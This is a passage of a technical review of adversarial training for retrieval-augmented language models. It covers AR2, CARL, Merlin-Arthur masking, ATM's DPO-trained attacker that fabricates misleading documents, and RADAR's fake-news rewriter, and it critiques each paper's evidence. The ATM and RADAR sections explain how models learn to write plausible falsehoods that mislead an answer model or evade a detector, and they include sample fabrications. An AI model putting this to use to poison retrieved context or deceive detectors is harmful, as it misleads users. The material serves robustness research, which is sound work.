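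$$-\log p_\phi(d\mid q;\{d,d^-\}) = \log\left(1+e^{D_\phi(q,d^-)-D_\phi(q,d)}\right)$$

If the ranker gives the labelled Falcon passage a score of 4, the Chewbacca passage 2 and the whale passage −3, the rewards for proposing the two negatives are about 0.13 and 0.001. The reward for an unlabelled passage that also names Lando and scores 4 would be 0.69. The retriever therefore gets the highest reward for finding correct passages that nobody labelled, which is what a good search model should do. But the next update trains the ranker to score that passage below the labelled one.

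Training starts with a warm-up, in which the retriever and then the ranker learn in the ordinary way. Ten iterations follow, each with three steps:

1. The retriever trains for 1,500 batches while the ranker stays fixed. For each question, the system takes the 100 top-ranked negatives and draws 15 at random.
2. The system recomputes the vector of every passage in the corpus and rebuilds the search index. Without this refresh, the negatives would reflect an older retriever.
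3. The ranker trains for 500 batches on negatives from the new index.

The retriever's loss also has a distillation term, the cross-entropy between the ranker's probabilities and the retriever's over the same 16 passages, which pulls the retriever's ranking towards the ranker's. Zhang and colleagues added it because the adversarial reward alone tends to concentrate nearly all the probability on a few passages, which limits how many others the retriever explores. The entropy of the retriever's probabilities over its top 15 results was 2.10 with the term and 1.70 without it. Equal probabilities would give 2.71.

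### AR2's results and what they can separate

Recall at 5 (R@5) is the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages. The middle row shows coCondenser, which had or tied the best earlier scores.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, R@5 | TriviaQA, R@5 | MS MARCO, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR2 after warm-up only | 69.7 | 74.4 | 34.8 |
| coCondenser | 75.8 | 76.8 | 38.2 |
| AR2 after adversarial training | 77.9 | 78.2 | 39.5 |

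The ranker improved as well. On Natural Questions, the warm-up ranker put a passage containing the answer first for 61.1% of questions when reordering the final retriever's results, and the trained ranker did so for 65.6%. Both models therefore improved, whereas in IRGAN's pairwise version one improved while the other declined.

Zhang and colleagues varied several parts of the method on Natural Questions:

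| Version | R@1 | R@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AR2 | 58.7 | 77.9 |
| No distillation term | 57.8 | 77.3 |
| No distillation term, 1 negative instead of 15 | 56.3 | 76.4 |
| No retrieval-specific pre-training | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| IRGAN's objective with AR2's two models | 55.2 | 75.2 |
| Warm-up only | 48.3 | 69.7 |

Each part adds a point or two, and even training with IRGAN's objective raises R@5 by 5.5 points over the warm-up. The stronger models and the refreshed negatives therefore probably account for much of the improvement. Going from 1 negative to 15 tripled the time per batch and raised R@5 by less than a point.

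They also retrained ANCE from the same warm-up retriever, and AR2 stayed ahead of it throughout training. They estimate that AR2 also trained faster, taking 9.1 hours to ANCE's 16 on eight A100 processors, excluding pre-training and warm-up. But this comparison can't show that the competition itself helps, because ANCE has no ranker to learn from. AR2's retriever is rewarded for giving high probability to passages that a more accurate model scores highly, which amounts to learning from a teacher. In the published formulas, only the distillation term directly raises the retriever's score for the labelled passage, yet removing it lowers R@5 by just 0.6 points. The ablations remove this openly cooperative term but never the adversarial one. Training the retriever only by distillation from the ranker, with the same refreshed negatives, would show how much the adversarial reward adds.

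The evidence on false negatives has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ranker generalises well enough to resist wrong labels, and that the graded scores it passes to the retriever reduce the damage. They don't report how many of the proposed negatives were actually relevant, or compare AR2 with a version that filters those out.

### Better labels instead of a better opponent

Much of the work on hard negatives since then has tried to avoid passages that are actually correct. SimANS, described in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), samples passages that rank near the labelled one and are neither very hard nor very easy, since the hardest are the most likely to be correct. NV-Retriever (2024) drops candidates whose scores are too close to the labelled passage's.

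More recent methods have a language model read the candidates. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini screen the training data for false negatives and the more expensive GPT-4o check what it flagged. They write that up to 56% of MS MARCO's training examples contain at least one false negative, though the counts in their table give 67%, and 33% for Natural Questions. They trained two retrievers on different versions of the data and tested them on 16 search datasets from BeIR. The scores are nDCG@10, which rewards relevant results near the top and has a maximum of 1.

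| False negatives in training | E5 (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as negatives | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Removed | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabelled as correct | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling false negatives helped more than removing them, presumably because it also adds correct examples. Cross-encoder rankers also improved when trained on the relabelled data, which is evidence against relying on AR2's ranker to resist wrong labels. *ARHN* (2026) used openly available language models for the same kind of relabelling. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites work in which a language model's judgements removed false negatives more effectively than a score threshold.

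### What changes when the opponent is an answer model

An adversary that can only select passages from a corpus returns natural text. A deployed search system could return the same passages, and they don't have the inconsistencies of RAAT's edited ones. But the adversary can't invent a passage in which Boba Fett owned the Falcon, so it can train a model against only the deliberate falsehoods already in the corpus.

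Correct passages should do less harm when the opponent is an answer model, as in CARL. A ranker trained on a false negative learns to rank a correct passage low. An answer model is still trained to write "Lando Calrissian" whichever passages the adversary adds, so a correct passage only makes the example easier. The reward can also steer the adversary away from correct passages. AR2's retriever gets the highest reward for passages that look relevant, and correct passages look the most relevant. If the reward were instead the answer model's loss, a passage that names Lando would usually get very little reward, because it lowers the loss.

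## A retriever trained to challenge the answer model

CARL (Co-opetition Adversarial Learning) replaces AR2's ranker with an answer model. *Compete to Complete* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) frames the training as a minimax game. The retriever learns to return both useful documents and useless ones that challenge the answer model, while the answer model learns to find the useful evidence and ignore the rest. "Co-opetition" is a business term for rivals who also cooperate.

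### CARL's training loop

The retriever starts from DPR, a dense retriever published in 2020, and the default answer model is Qwen2 7B. After a warm-up that gives both models a reasonable starting point, the system repeats an iteration with three parts:

- The answer model trains to give the correct answer from contexts that include useless documents.
- The retriever trains on the adversarial objective plus a cross-entropy term. Liu and colleagues describe this term as distilling knowledge into the retriever, so it plays a cooperative role like that of AR2's distillation term.
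- The system rebuilds the search index, as in AR2.

An iteration takes about 43 minutes on one A800 processor, and rebuilding the index accounts for 80% of that. Scores level off after about ten iterations on most datasets and after about seven on dialogue. Training CARL takes 6.8 hours on average, compared with 1.2 hours for ATLAS, an earlier method that trains the retriever and answer model together without an adversary. The published totals equal the time per iteration multiplied by the number of iterations, so they seem to leave out CARL's warm-up.

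At test time, users depend on this same retriever to find useful documents, even though it learned to supply useless ones during training.

### Can one retriever both help and mislead?

Suppose the game were purely competitive. Let $\theta$ be the answer model's parameters, and let a retriever with parameters $\psi$ pick passage $d$ for question $q$ with probability $p_\psi(d\mid q)$. The objective would be

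$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_\psi(d\mid q)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta,(q,d),y)\big]$$

With the same policy gradient as in IRGAN, the push on each passage's score is $p_\psi(d\mid q)$ times the difference between that passage's loss and the average loss. Here are invented numbers for the Falcon question, with one passage in the context at a time and an average loss of 1.42:

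| Passage | Retriever's probability | Answer model's loss | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han wins the ship from Lando | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Han flies the ship with Chewbacca | 0.3 | 3.0 | +0.47 |
| Blue whales eat krill | 0.1 | 4.0 | +0.26 |

The strongest push is against the golden passage. A retriever trained this way would learn to hide the answer.

Adding a reward for helpfulness doesn't solve the problem if it acts on the same probabilities. A retriever trained to *lower* the answer model's loss gets the last column with the signs reversed, so with weight $a$ on helping and $b$ on misleading, the total push is $(b-a)$ times that column. If the weights are equal, the push is zero and the retriever learns nothing; otherwise it trains toward the goal with the larger weight, but more slowly.

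The two goals become compatible if the useful and useless documents come from different parts of the ranking. Liu and colleagues call their negatives hard, but they choose the least relevant documents. A good ranking puts useful documents at the top and useless ones at the bottom, so a retriever that improves at search can supply both. This removes most of the conflict but also weakens the adversary, to a degree that depends on the pool. The least relevant passage in all of Wikipedia might be about whales, while the least relevant of the top hundred results would probably still be about *Star Wars*.

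Among retrieved passages that don't contain the answer, those ranked highest tend to be the most likely to mislead a model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Distracting Effect* by giving a model one such passage and telling it to output a fixed refusal if the passage didn't answer the question. A passage's distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of that refusal. The average effect fell steadily further down the ranking. Adding a reranker raised it in the top five positions, so the wrong passages that a better search system ranks highly are also more likely to mislead the model. Drawing negatives from the bottom of the list therefore leaves out the most misleading passages.

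After training, CARL's retriever found answers more often than the original DPR. On Natural Questions, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 results rose from 79.4% to 82.5%, and the share for the top 100 rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. Ordinary training on hard negatives might have improved retrieval as much.

### Results with the same answer model

Liu and colleagues tested CARL on seven datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA for question answering, FEVER for checking claims, T-REx and zsRE for filling in missing facts about an entity, and Wizard of Wikipedia for dialogue. CARL ranked first on four of the seven. Its average score was 3.1 points higher than ATLAS's and 2.7 points higher than that of RAAT, which adapts only the answer model.

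Those averages come from different answer models, because ATLAS used a T5 model and RAAT used Llama 2 7B. Liu and colleagues also ran CARL with each of these models on four datasets, which is a fairer comparison. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, FEVER and zsRE by accuracy, and WOW by F1.

| Answer model | Method | Natural Questions | FEVER | zsRE | WOW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
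| T5 base | ATLAS | 43.6 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 15.5 | 52.4 |
| T5 base | CARL | 46.6 | 81.7 | 75.1 | 27.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | RAAT | 45.4 | 78.7 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | CARL | 46.0 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 28.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | CARL | 47.6 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 29.1 | 60.8 |

CARL leads RAAT by 4.1 points on these four datasets with Qwen2 but by only 1.6 with the Llama model that RAAT uses, so the newer answer model accounts for more than half of the 4.1-point lead. On Natural Questions, the lead with Llama is 0.6 points. CARL's lead over ATLAS is larger, but more than half of it comes from dialogue, where ATLAS does unusually badly. The CARL paper reports that the differences are significant in tests over several random seeds, which is better evidence than RAAT's single runs. But these tests compare whole systems, so they don't show which part of CARL caused the improvement.

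The size of the answer model made little difference on Natural Questions. A Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters scored 46.0, level with Llama 2 7B and 1.6 points below the Qwen2 model 14 times its size. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from an improved retriever rather than from the answer model learning to resist difficult passages, which would probably help a stronger model more. However, larger answer models did help more on FEVER and zsRE.

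The two newer retrievers, E5 and coCondenser, unexpectedly averaged 57.2 and 58.2, below DPR's 60.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger retrievers help and describe E5 as weaker. DPR may instead have scored higher because they tuned the training settings for it.

All of these tests use ordinary search results, with no false or misleading passages added to the context. The scores therefore measure overall accuracy, and robustness to noise only indirectly.

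### The missing fixed-negative control

The version closest to a fixed hard-negative control keeps the original DPR retriever frozen. The answer model still trains on retrieved documents, but the negatives no longer adapt to it. This version's performance fell to about the level of the plain RAG baseline on question answering and fact filling, and dropped less on dialogue.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains depend on the two models adapting to each other. However, the frozen retriever also does the searching at test time, so the full system benefits from both adaptive negatives during training and better passages during the test. The experiment can't separate these effects. Pairing the answer model trained on frozen negatives with CARL's trained retriever would isolate the effect of the negatives. If the scores recovered, the gain would come mostly from better search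 rather than from training the answer model on adaptive negatives.

Removing the cross-entropy term, which is the cooperative part of the design, lowered scores on every task, most of all on FEVER. This shows that cooperation helps, but Liu and colleagues ran no experiment that removed only the competition. They argue that the parts depend on each other too closely for ordinary ablations, since removing one changes what the other learns. That makes ablations harder to interpret, but the system could still be compared with a purely cooperative one trained for the same number of iterations. They acknowledge in their limitations that they did not separate the effects of cooperation and competition, and that they lack conclusive evidence for their central hypothesis that competition is especially good at aligning retrievers with answer models.

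Instead of running ablations, they tested each trained model on its own. Without retrieved documents, the answer model's exact match score on Natural Questions rose from 22.1 to 33.9, which they attribute to better "intrinsic reasoning ability". But the baseline was a Qwen2 model without fine-tuning, so the gain could come from learning to give short answers or from facts in the training questions. A model fine-tuned on the same questions without an adversary would have been a better baseline.

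In one of their error cases, CARL was asked in which sitcom Penelope Wilton played the wife of Richard Briers. It answered *The Good Life*, but the correct answer is *Ever Decreasing Circles*. They blame a factually incorrect negative document, but the excerpt they print correctly pairs Briers with Felicity Kendal in *The Good Life*. This looks more like relevant noise, a true passage about another of the actor's sitcoms. The training should have taught the model to resist this kind of noise.

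### A second query vector for misleading passages

Keeping the helpful and misleading retrievers separate avoids the conflict, and it need not require a second trained model. Amiraz and colleagues built an *answer-skewed* retriever by changing only the vector that represents the question. If $E_Q(q)$ is the question's usual vector and $E_D(a)$ is the vector of the correct answer, the new query is

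$$E_Q(q)-\lambda E_D(a)$$

A passage's score is then its similarity to the question minus $\lambda$ times its similarity to the answer. The best results came with $\lambda=1$. Suppose the golden Falcon passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.70 to "Lando Calrissian", and the Chewbacca passage has 0.75 and 0.30. The ordinary retriever ranks the golden passage first. The skewed one scores them 0.10 and 0.45 and returns the Chewbacca passage. A retrieved passage can still contain the answer, so they also discarded passages that contained it or that a separate language model judged to support it.

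Both retrievers can use the same index because the passage vectors stay the same, but the ordinary retriever never learns to mislead. The misleading one needs the correct answer as input, so it can't run by accident in a deployed system, where nobody knows the answer yet.

Unlike in CARL, the skewed retriever doesn't respond to the answer model's progress, so this method isn't adversarial training in the same sense. Amiraz and colleagues combined the retriever's passages with others from ordinary search and from a language model, then fine-tuned on the resulting fixed set. Accuracy was up to 7.5% higher than after fine-tuning on conventional retrieval data. They also found that passages that distracted one model tended to distract others, across seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. If the same holds across stages of training, a fixed set of hard passages would stay hard, and rebuilding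 the index for each new version of the answer model would help little. It may not hold, because robustness training is supposed to change which passages distract a model.

### Separate helpers and adversaries

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, keep the two roles separate and make both adapt to the answer model. The design comes from interactive proofs, in which a verifier judges evidence from provers it can't trust. Merlin edits the retrieved context to make the correct answer as probable as possible, and Morgana edits it to provoke a wrong one. The answer model, Arthur, isn't told which of them made the edits.

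Neither of them searches the corpus or writes text. They hide parts of an existing context:

1. The system hides one sentence (or one token) at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change.
2. Merlin hides the 60% of the context whose removal most favours the correct answer. Morgana hides the 60% whose removal most favours an answer that is neither correct nor a refusal.
3. Arthur trains on the original context and both edited versions. After Morgana's edits, the loss treats both the correct answer and a refusal as valid targets.

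Testing each part separately avoids searching every combination, but it can miss parts that mislead only in combination. Morgana also can't add a name that the passage doesn't contain, such as Boba Fett. She could cut "Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian" to its first six words, which would make a model more likely to answer "Han Solo".

Training Arthur to refuse when Morgana removes the evidence gives it an alternative to memorising the answer. The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer on Morgana's contexts, among questions they answered correctly from the full context. Each cell lists the percentage for ordinary fine-tuning first and for Merlin-Arthur training second.

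| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 → 96 | 26 → 90 | 91 → 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78 → 97 | 28 → 92 | 95 → 93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84 → 98 | 24 → 92 | 92 → 85 |

The gain on HotpotQA is large, and accuracy on the full contexts stayed within 3 points of ordinary fine-tuning. But HotpotQA has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning never rewards a refusal. Much of the gain may come from adding contexts where refusing is allowed. Training with random masking and the same targets would test this. On TriviaQA, the adversary did not improve results, and Qwen3 got worse. The evaluation also uses the same kind of masking as the training.

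Deiseroth and colleagues trained the retriever only after the answer model had converged. They used Merlin's successful contexts as extra positives and Morgana's as hard negatives, so the retriever learned to *avoid* evidence that misleads the answer model. The share of questions for which it ranked the right document first was 2 to 11 points higher than for a baseline without these contexts. They had first weakened the retriever by resetting its last two layers, to leave room for improvement, so a strong retriever would probably gain less.

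### Cooperative training with noise added by hand

A retriever can also learn from the answer model without misleading it. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher, which writes the search queries, and an answer model, which may abstain. The searcher's reward is $s(1-v)$, where $s=1$ if the evidence is sufficient and $v=1$ if the answer model abstains. The searcher is rewarded for finding the golden Falcon passage even if the answer model writes "Han Solo", but not if the answer model abstains. The answer model is rewarded for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and for abstaining when it isn't.

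The system has no adversary, and its noise comes from a fixed procedure that adds irrelevant or weakly related documents to sufficient evidence. Without this noise, the answer model became too cautious and rejected usable evidence. On Qwen3 8B, the full method averaged an exact match of 47.2 over seven question collections, against 45.6 for the best baselines. Removing the noise lowered the average by 2.6 points. Replacing the searcher's reward with plain answer correctness lowered it by 1.6 points, and replacing the reward with evidence sufficiency alone lowered it by 2.2, although more than half of the 2.2-point drop came from one small collection. The fixed noise procedure therefore contributed at least as much as the adaptive reward.

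Most of these experiments used one set of parameters for both roles. When Park and colleagues gave each role its own small set of added parameters, the shared version scored slightly higher early in training, but the separate versions scored higher by the end. They attribute this to less interference between the two objectives. Helping and misleading conflict more than searching and answering do, so the case for separate parameters would be even stronger for a retriever trained both to help and to mislead.

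In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang likewise train a reranker and an answer model as peers with a shared objective. No published work seems to compare CARL with either cooperative method using the same retriever, answer model and data.

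## Training a language model to write misleading documents

The attacker in ATM writes its own misleading documents, whereas a retriever can only return documents that already exist. For the attacker, Zhu and colleagues used a chat version of Mistral 7B, which had produced good fabrications in a pilot test. They trained it against an answer model built on Llama 2 7B.

### How the attacker builds a context

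The attacker receives the question, one of the top-ranked search results, and an instruction to write a closely related document containing false information. It uses the search result as an example of what a document should look like, which makes the fabrication harder to recognise by its style. The attacker repeats this several times per question, choosing words with some randomness so that the fabrications differ. ATM then adds them to the retrieved documents and shuffles the whole list.

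It is unclear whether the attacker is given the correct answer. The paper describes the answer as part of the instruction, included to stop the attacker from writing it into a fabrication. But the printed template has places only for the question and the example document. An attacker that isn't given the answer may include it in a fabrication.

The shuffling is not learned, and it puts the documents in a random order rather than the most harmful one. Zhu and colleagues included it because a language model's answers depend on the order of the documents, and models often miss useful information in the middle of a long list. Ten documents have about 3.6 million possible orders, so computing the loss on all of them is impractical, but ATM could have computed it on a few and used the worst.

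### Perplexity as the reward

The attacker earns a reward for making the correct answer improbable. The answer model reads one fabrication $d'$ with the question $q$, and the reward is its perplexity on the correct answer $a$, which has $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(a\mid q,d') = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t};\,q,d')\right\}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token loss. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 5 means that it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step.

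Suppose "Lando Calrissian" takes three tokens and the attacker has written two fabrications:

| Fabrication | Probabilities of the three tokens | Their product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.71 |
| B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.01 | 4.64 |

B receives the higher reward. The scores come from the current answer model, so a type of lie stops earning a high reward once that model has learned to resist it.

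### Direct preference optimisation

The attacker chooses discrete words, so no gradient can pass from the perplexity back through the document. IRGAN had the same problem and trained its selector with a policy gradient. ATM instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced for training language models on human preferences.

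The usual way to do that is reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a reference model. With the attacker $A_\theta$ in place of a chat model, the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{d'\sim A_\theta}\big[r(q,d')\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[A_\theta(d'\mid q)\,\|\,A_{\text{ref}}(d'\mid q)\big]$$

The second term measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $A_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible attacker gives each document a probability proportional to $A_{\text{ref}}(d'\mid q)\,e^{r(q,d')/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which turns out to be $\beta\log(A_\theta/A_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every document on a given question. The extra term cancels when two documents are compared, which leaves a loss that needs only pairs of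 a preferred and a rejected document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{A_\theta(d'_{\text{win}}\mid q)}{A_{\text{ref}}(d'_{\text{win}}\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{A_\theta(d'_{\text{lose}}\mid q)}{A_{\text{ref}}(d'_{\text{lose}}\mid q)}\right)$$

For each question, ATM takes the fabrication with the highest perplexity as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser, and ignores the rest. The reference model is the attacker before any adversarial training. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes ATM's reference model the same way.

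The reference model limits drift by weakening the updates as the attacker moves away from it. Let $m$ be the difference between the two log ratios in the loss. The gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, when the attacker and the reference are identical. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor falls to about 0.05 when $m$ reaches 30, which for a 200-token winner takes an average rise of only 0.15 in each token's log-probability. With $\beta=0.5$, it falls that far when $m$ reaches 6, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the attacker closer to its starting point.

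This restraint is incomplete because the loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios. The loss also falls when both documents become less probable, as long as the loser's probability drops faster. The probability they lose goes to other texts, which may resemble neither document.

ATM's pairs also leave out how far apart the two rewards were. In the preference model behind DPO, a document with a reward of 4.64 would beat one with 1.71 about 95% of the time, while a document with 1.72 would beat it about half the time. ATM always labels the higher scorer as the winner, so both pairs would count equally in training. If all the fabrications for a question are about equally misleading, the attacker learns from noise. Requiring a minimum reward gap between winner and loser would prevent this.

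### What perplexity leaves out

A document can score high by omitting the answer. Suppose the answer model hasn't learned who owned the Falcon. Its loss might be 4.0 (a perplexity of about 55) when it is given only the blue whale passage, and 3.5 (a perplexity of about 33) when it is given a fabrication that names Boba Fett. The blue whale passage then gets the higher reward, although only the Boba Fett document would persuade anyone of something false. Subtracting the model's perplexity without any document wouldn't change this ranking, because that number is the same for every document paired with the question.

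The reward works better on questions that the answer model can already answer, because the whale passage then leaves "Lando Calrissian" fairly probable. To raise the perplexity, the attacker has to write something misleading. When the answer model can't answer the question, only the instruction and the reference model keep the attacker on topic.

Amiraz and colleagues calculate a passage's distracting effect from how likely a model is to abstain, and this score would separate the two documents. The whale passage should score near 0 because it makes the model likely to abstain, while the Boba Fett document should score near 1. The score couldn't replace perplexity, since a passage with the correct answer also makes the model unlikely to abstain. Training the attacker would require both scores, or a reward for making one particular wrong answer probable.

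ATM also scores each fabrication alone, although the answer model later receives it alongside real passages. A document that says the ship was Boba Fett's may be persuasive by itself but fail beside a golden passage. Conversely, a fabrication claiming that the story about Lando Calrissian comes from a discarded script may score poorly alone, because it contains the correct name, which probably lowers both the perplexity and the attacker's reward. Next to the golden passage, it might do more damage than any other document because it discredits that passage.

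Scoring documents individually also ignores their combined effect. Five fabrications that all name Boba Fett are probably more convincing than five that name different people, but the reward doesn't distinguish between these sets. ATM could fix both problems by scoring each candidate within the full list, but the answer model would then have to read about ten documents per score instead of one.

The reward also doesn't require a fabrication to be believable. In *DMI-RAG*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) address this problem for knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked triples such as "Han Solo – won ship from – Lando". They also train a corrupting model with DPO, but they penalize trivial corruptions, such as ones that disconnect parts of the graph. A companion model makes harmless changes to the same graph. Removing the companion lowered the answer model's exact-match score by 7.4 points,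 which they attribute to the corrupting model falling back on trivial noise. They don't report removing the penalty alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

### What the attacker learned in three rounds

Zhu and colleagues show two fabrications from each round for the question of which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*. The correct answer is Padmé Amidala.

| Round | Fabrication with the higher perplexity | Fabrication with the lower perplexity |
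|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is best known as Queen Amidala, but rumour has it that she also played a secret Sith Lord | She is known as Padmé Amidala, but rumour has it that she also played the young Leia |
| 2 | She played "Dutchess Satine Kryze", and not Amidala | She plays a new character, the pilot Sabrina O'Malley |
| 3 | She played "Padmé Naboo", who is not the senator "Padmé Naboo Amidicla" | She played "Dr. Morbius", or possibly Anakin's bride "Padwet Naboo" |

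They describe a change from clumsy lies, which deny the truth or add irrelevant claims, to invented names that sound like real answers. That is fair, but the first round was clumsier than they suggest. The losing document contains the exact correct answer in its first sentence, and the winning one contains half of it. This suggests that the attacker either didn't know the answer or ignored the request to avoid it. DPO then taught it a useful but very basic lesson by training it away from the document that gave the full answer.

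By the third round, the winning name is wrong but shares "Padmé" with the right answer, so an answer model has to read carefully to reject it. The losing document is close to nonsense. It claims that a decoy called "Padwet Decoy" played the bride and was really a droid. A reward that ignores plausibility could easily allow such nonsense, but one question chosen for illustration can't show how common it was.

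The broader evidence is a plot of the answer model's loss on the attacker's fabrications, which shifts upwards from round to round. The paper doesn't specify which version of the answer model it used to measure the loss. If it used each round's own version, the result is impressive, because the answer model was being trained to resist the fabrications in the meantime. The loss could also rise either because the attacker invents better lies or merely because it has stopped revealing the answer, as in the Portman example. Scoring every round's fabrications with one frozen answer model, and counting how often it repeats the false name, would settle both points.

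### Removing the fabrications or the shuffling

Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts of the attack separately on Natural Questions, after one round of adversarial training. The fabrications in the test lists came from another model, Mixtral 8x7B.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | 55.73 |
| One round, full attack | 58.90 |
| One round, no shuffling | 56.68 |
| One round, no fabrications | 54.39 |

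Without fabrications, the extra round made the answer model slightly worse, so more practice on search results alone doesn't explain the gain.

With fabrications but no shuffling, the round gained only about 1 point instead of 3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shuffling helps by making the lists more varied. It may also prevent a shortcut. Their algorithm adds the fabrications to the front of the retrieved list, so without shuffling, the answer model could learn to skip the first few documents regardless of their content. They report no repeated runs and no test that would distinguish these explanations.

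The experiment doesn't test the attacker's training. In the algorithm as printed, the answer model trains on fabrications that the attacker wrote before its update in the same round, so the first round's fabrications come from an attacker that has been prompted but not yet trained with DPO. If the code works this way, the 4.5-point loss without fabrications shows that fabricated documents are useful training material and that an ordinary prompted model can supply them.

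### Written criticism instead of a score

ATM's preference pairs show the attacker which of two documents worked better, but not why. In *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where the task is detecting fake news, the attacker receives written criticism. This attacker, the rewriter, is a language model with about 4 billion parameters that turns real news articles into false ones, for example by changing a number or reversing an outcome. A much smaller classifier, the detector, reads each article with three retrieved news passages and estimates the probability that it is real. The rewriter also receives three retrieved passages, but only as examples of journalistic style.

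Training lasts five rounds. In each one:

1. The rewriter produces a false version of each of the same 500 articles.
2. The detector scores them. For every fake that it catches, a gradient-based method picks out the five words that most influenced its output.
3. The rewriter's original, untrained version reads the real article, the fake, the score and the five words. It writes down why the fake probably failed and how to improve it, and this goes into the rewriter's instructions for that article in the next round.
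4. The detector trains on the 500 fakes and 500 newly drawn real articles.
5. The rewriter makes one parameter update on one fake that fooled the detector. It also sees a recent successful fake as an example when it next writes.

The rewriter therefore makes only five updates during training, each on a single article. It adapts almost entirely through the changing instructions, whereas ATM's attacker stores what it learns in its parameters and can apply it to new questions without feedback.

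The criticism is also less direct than the name "verbal adversarial feedback" implies. The detector outputs only a number, and another model guesses the reasons for it by consulting the real article, which the detector may never have seen. In the paper's example, police don't yet know the cause of an explosion, and the rewriter changes this to a faulty gas line. The feedback is that the original gave no cause and that the rewriter should keep the uncertainty if the investigation is still open. If the rewriter followed that advice, the article would be true again, but the detector would still train on it as a fake. Ma and colleagues leave a human check of the rewritten facts to future work.

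The measure of detection was ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random real article a higher score than a random fake, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

| Rewriter's training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.18 | 75.13 | 75.58 |
| No written criticism | 71.22 | 73.55 | 72.61 |
| No successful example | 70.80 | 72.87 | 71.56 |
| Neither | 66.51 | 72.49 | 71.19 |
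| Fixed rewriter | 71.36 | 68.30 | 69.90 |

Removing the criticism worsened results by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and removing the successful example worsened them slightly more for every rewriter, so showing the rewriter what worked seems at least as useful as explaining what failed. Neither matters as much as the detector's access to retrieved evidence, which made a difference of 7 to 15 points.

The last two rows give a rough idea of the noise in these figures. A rewriter with neither kind of feedback differs from a fixed one mainly by its five small updates, so the two should score about the same. But the fixed rewriter's detector scored 4.9 points higher with Qwen3 and 4.2 points lower with Gemma 3. If chance alone can move a score that far, a gain of 3 points from criticism is weak evidence, even though all three rewriters showed a gain. The experiments also didn't include an attacker trained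 on a numerical reward, whether by DPO or a policy gradient, so they can't show that criticism works better than a numerical reward.

Criticism could still address a weakness of ATM's reward, which reduces the answer model's response to one number, its perplexity on the correct answer. A critic that saw the model's output could report that the model had ignored the Boba Fett document and trusted the golden passage, or that it had refused to answer.

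## Training the answer model against the attacker

To train ATM's answer model, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune Llama 2 7B on ordinary documents, then train it for up to three rounds on lists that mix search results with the attacker's fabrications.

### Initial tuning

The first stage uses the training questions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions in four tasks. For the Falcon question they would look like this:

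| Task | Documents in the context | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from search results | The retrieved list | Lando Calrissian |
| Reading comprehension | The golden passage only | Lando Calrissian |
| Closed-book answering | None | Lando Calrissian |
| Extraction | The retrieved list | The golden passage, word for word |

All four use the ordinary next-token loss. Zhu and colleagues added this stage because the fabrications are extremely misleading, and they wanted the answer model to start the adversarial rounds from a stable point.

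It probably also improves the attacker's reward, which is the answer model's perplexity on the correct answer. An untuned chat model tends to begin its answer with a full sentence, so it gives the bare name "Lando Calrissian" a low probability whatever the document contains. Once the model has learned to answer in a few words, its perplexity depends more on the document and less on the style of the answer.

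The closed-book task, like RetRobust, risks teaching the model to make things up, and none of the four tasks has a refusal as its target.

### The loss in each adversarial round

Let $D$ be the clean list of retrieved documents, and $D'$ the attacked list, which adds the fabrications. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, the loss is

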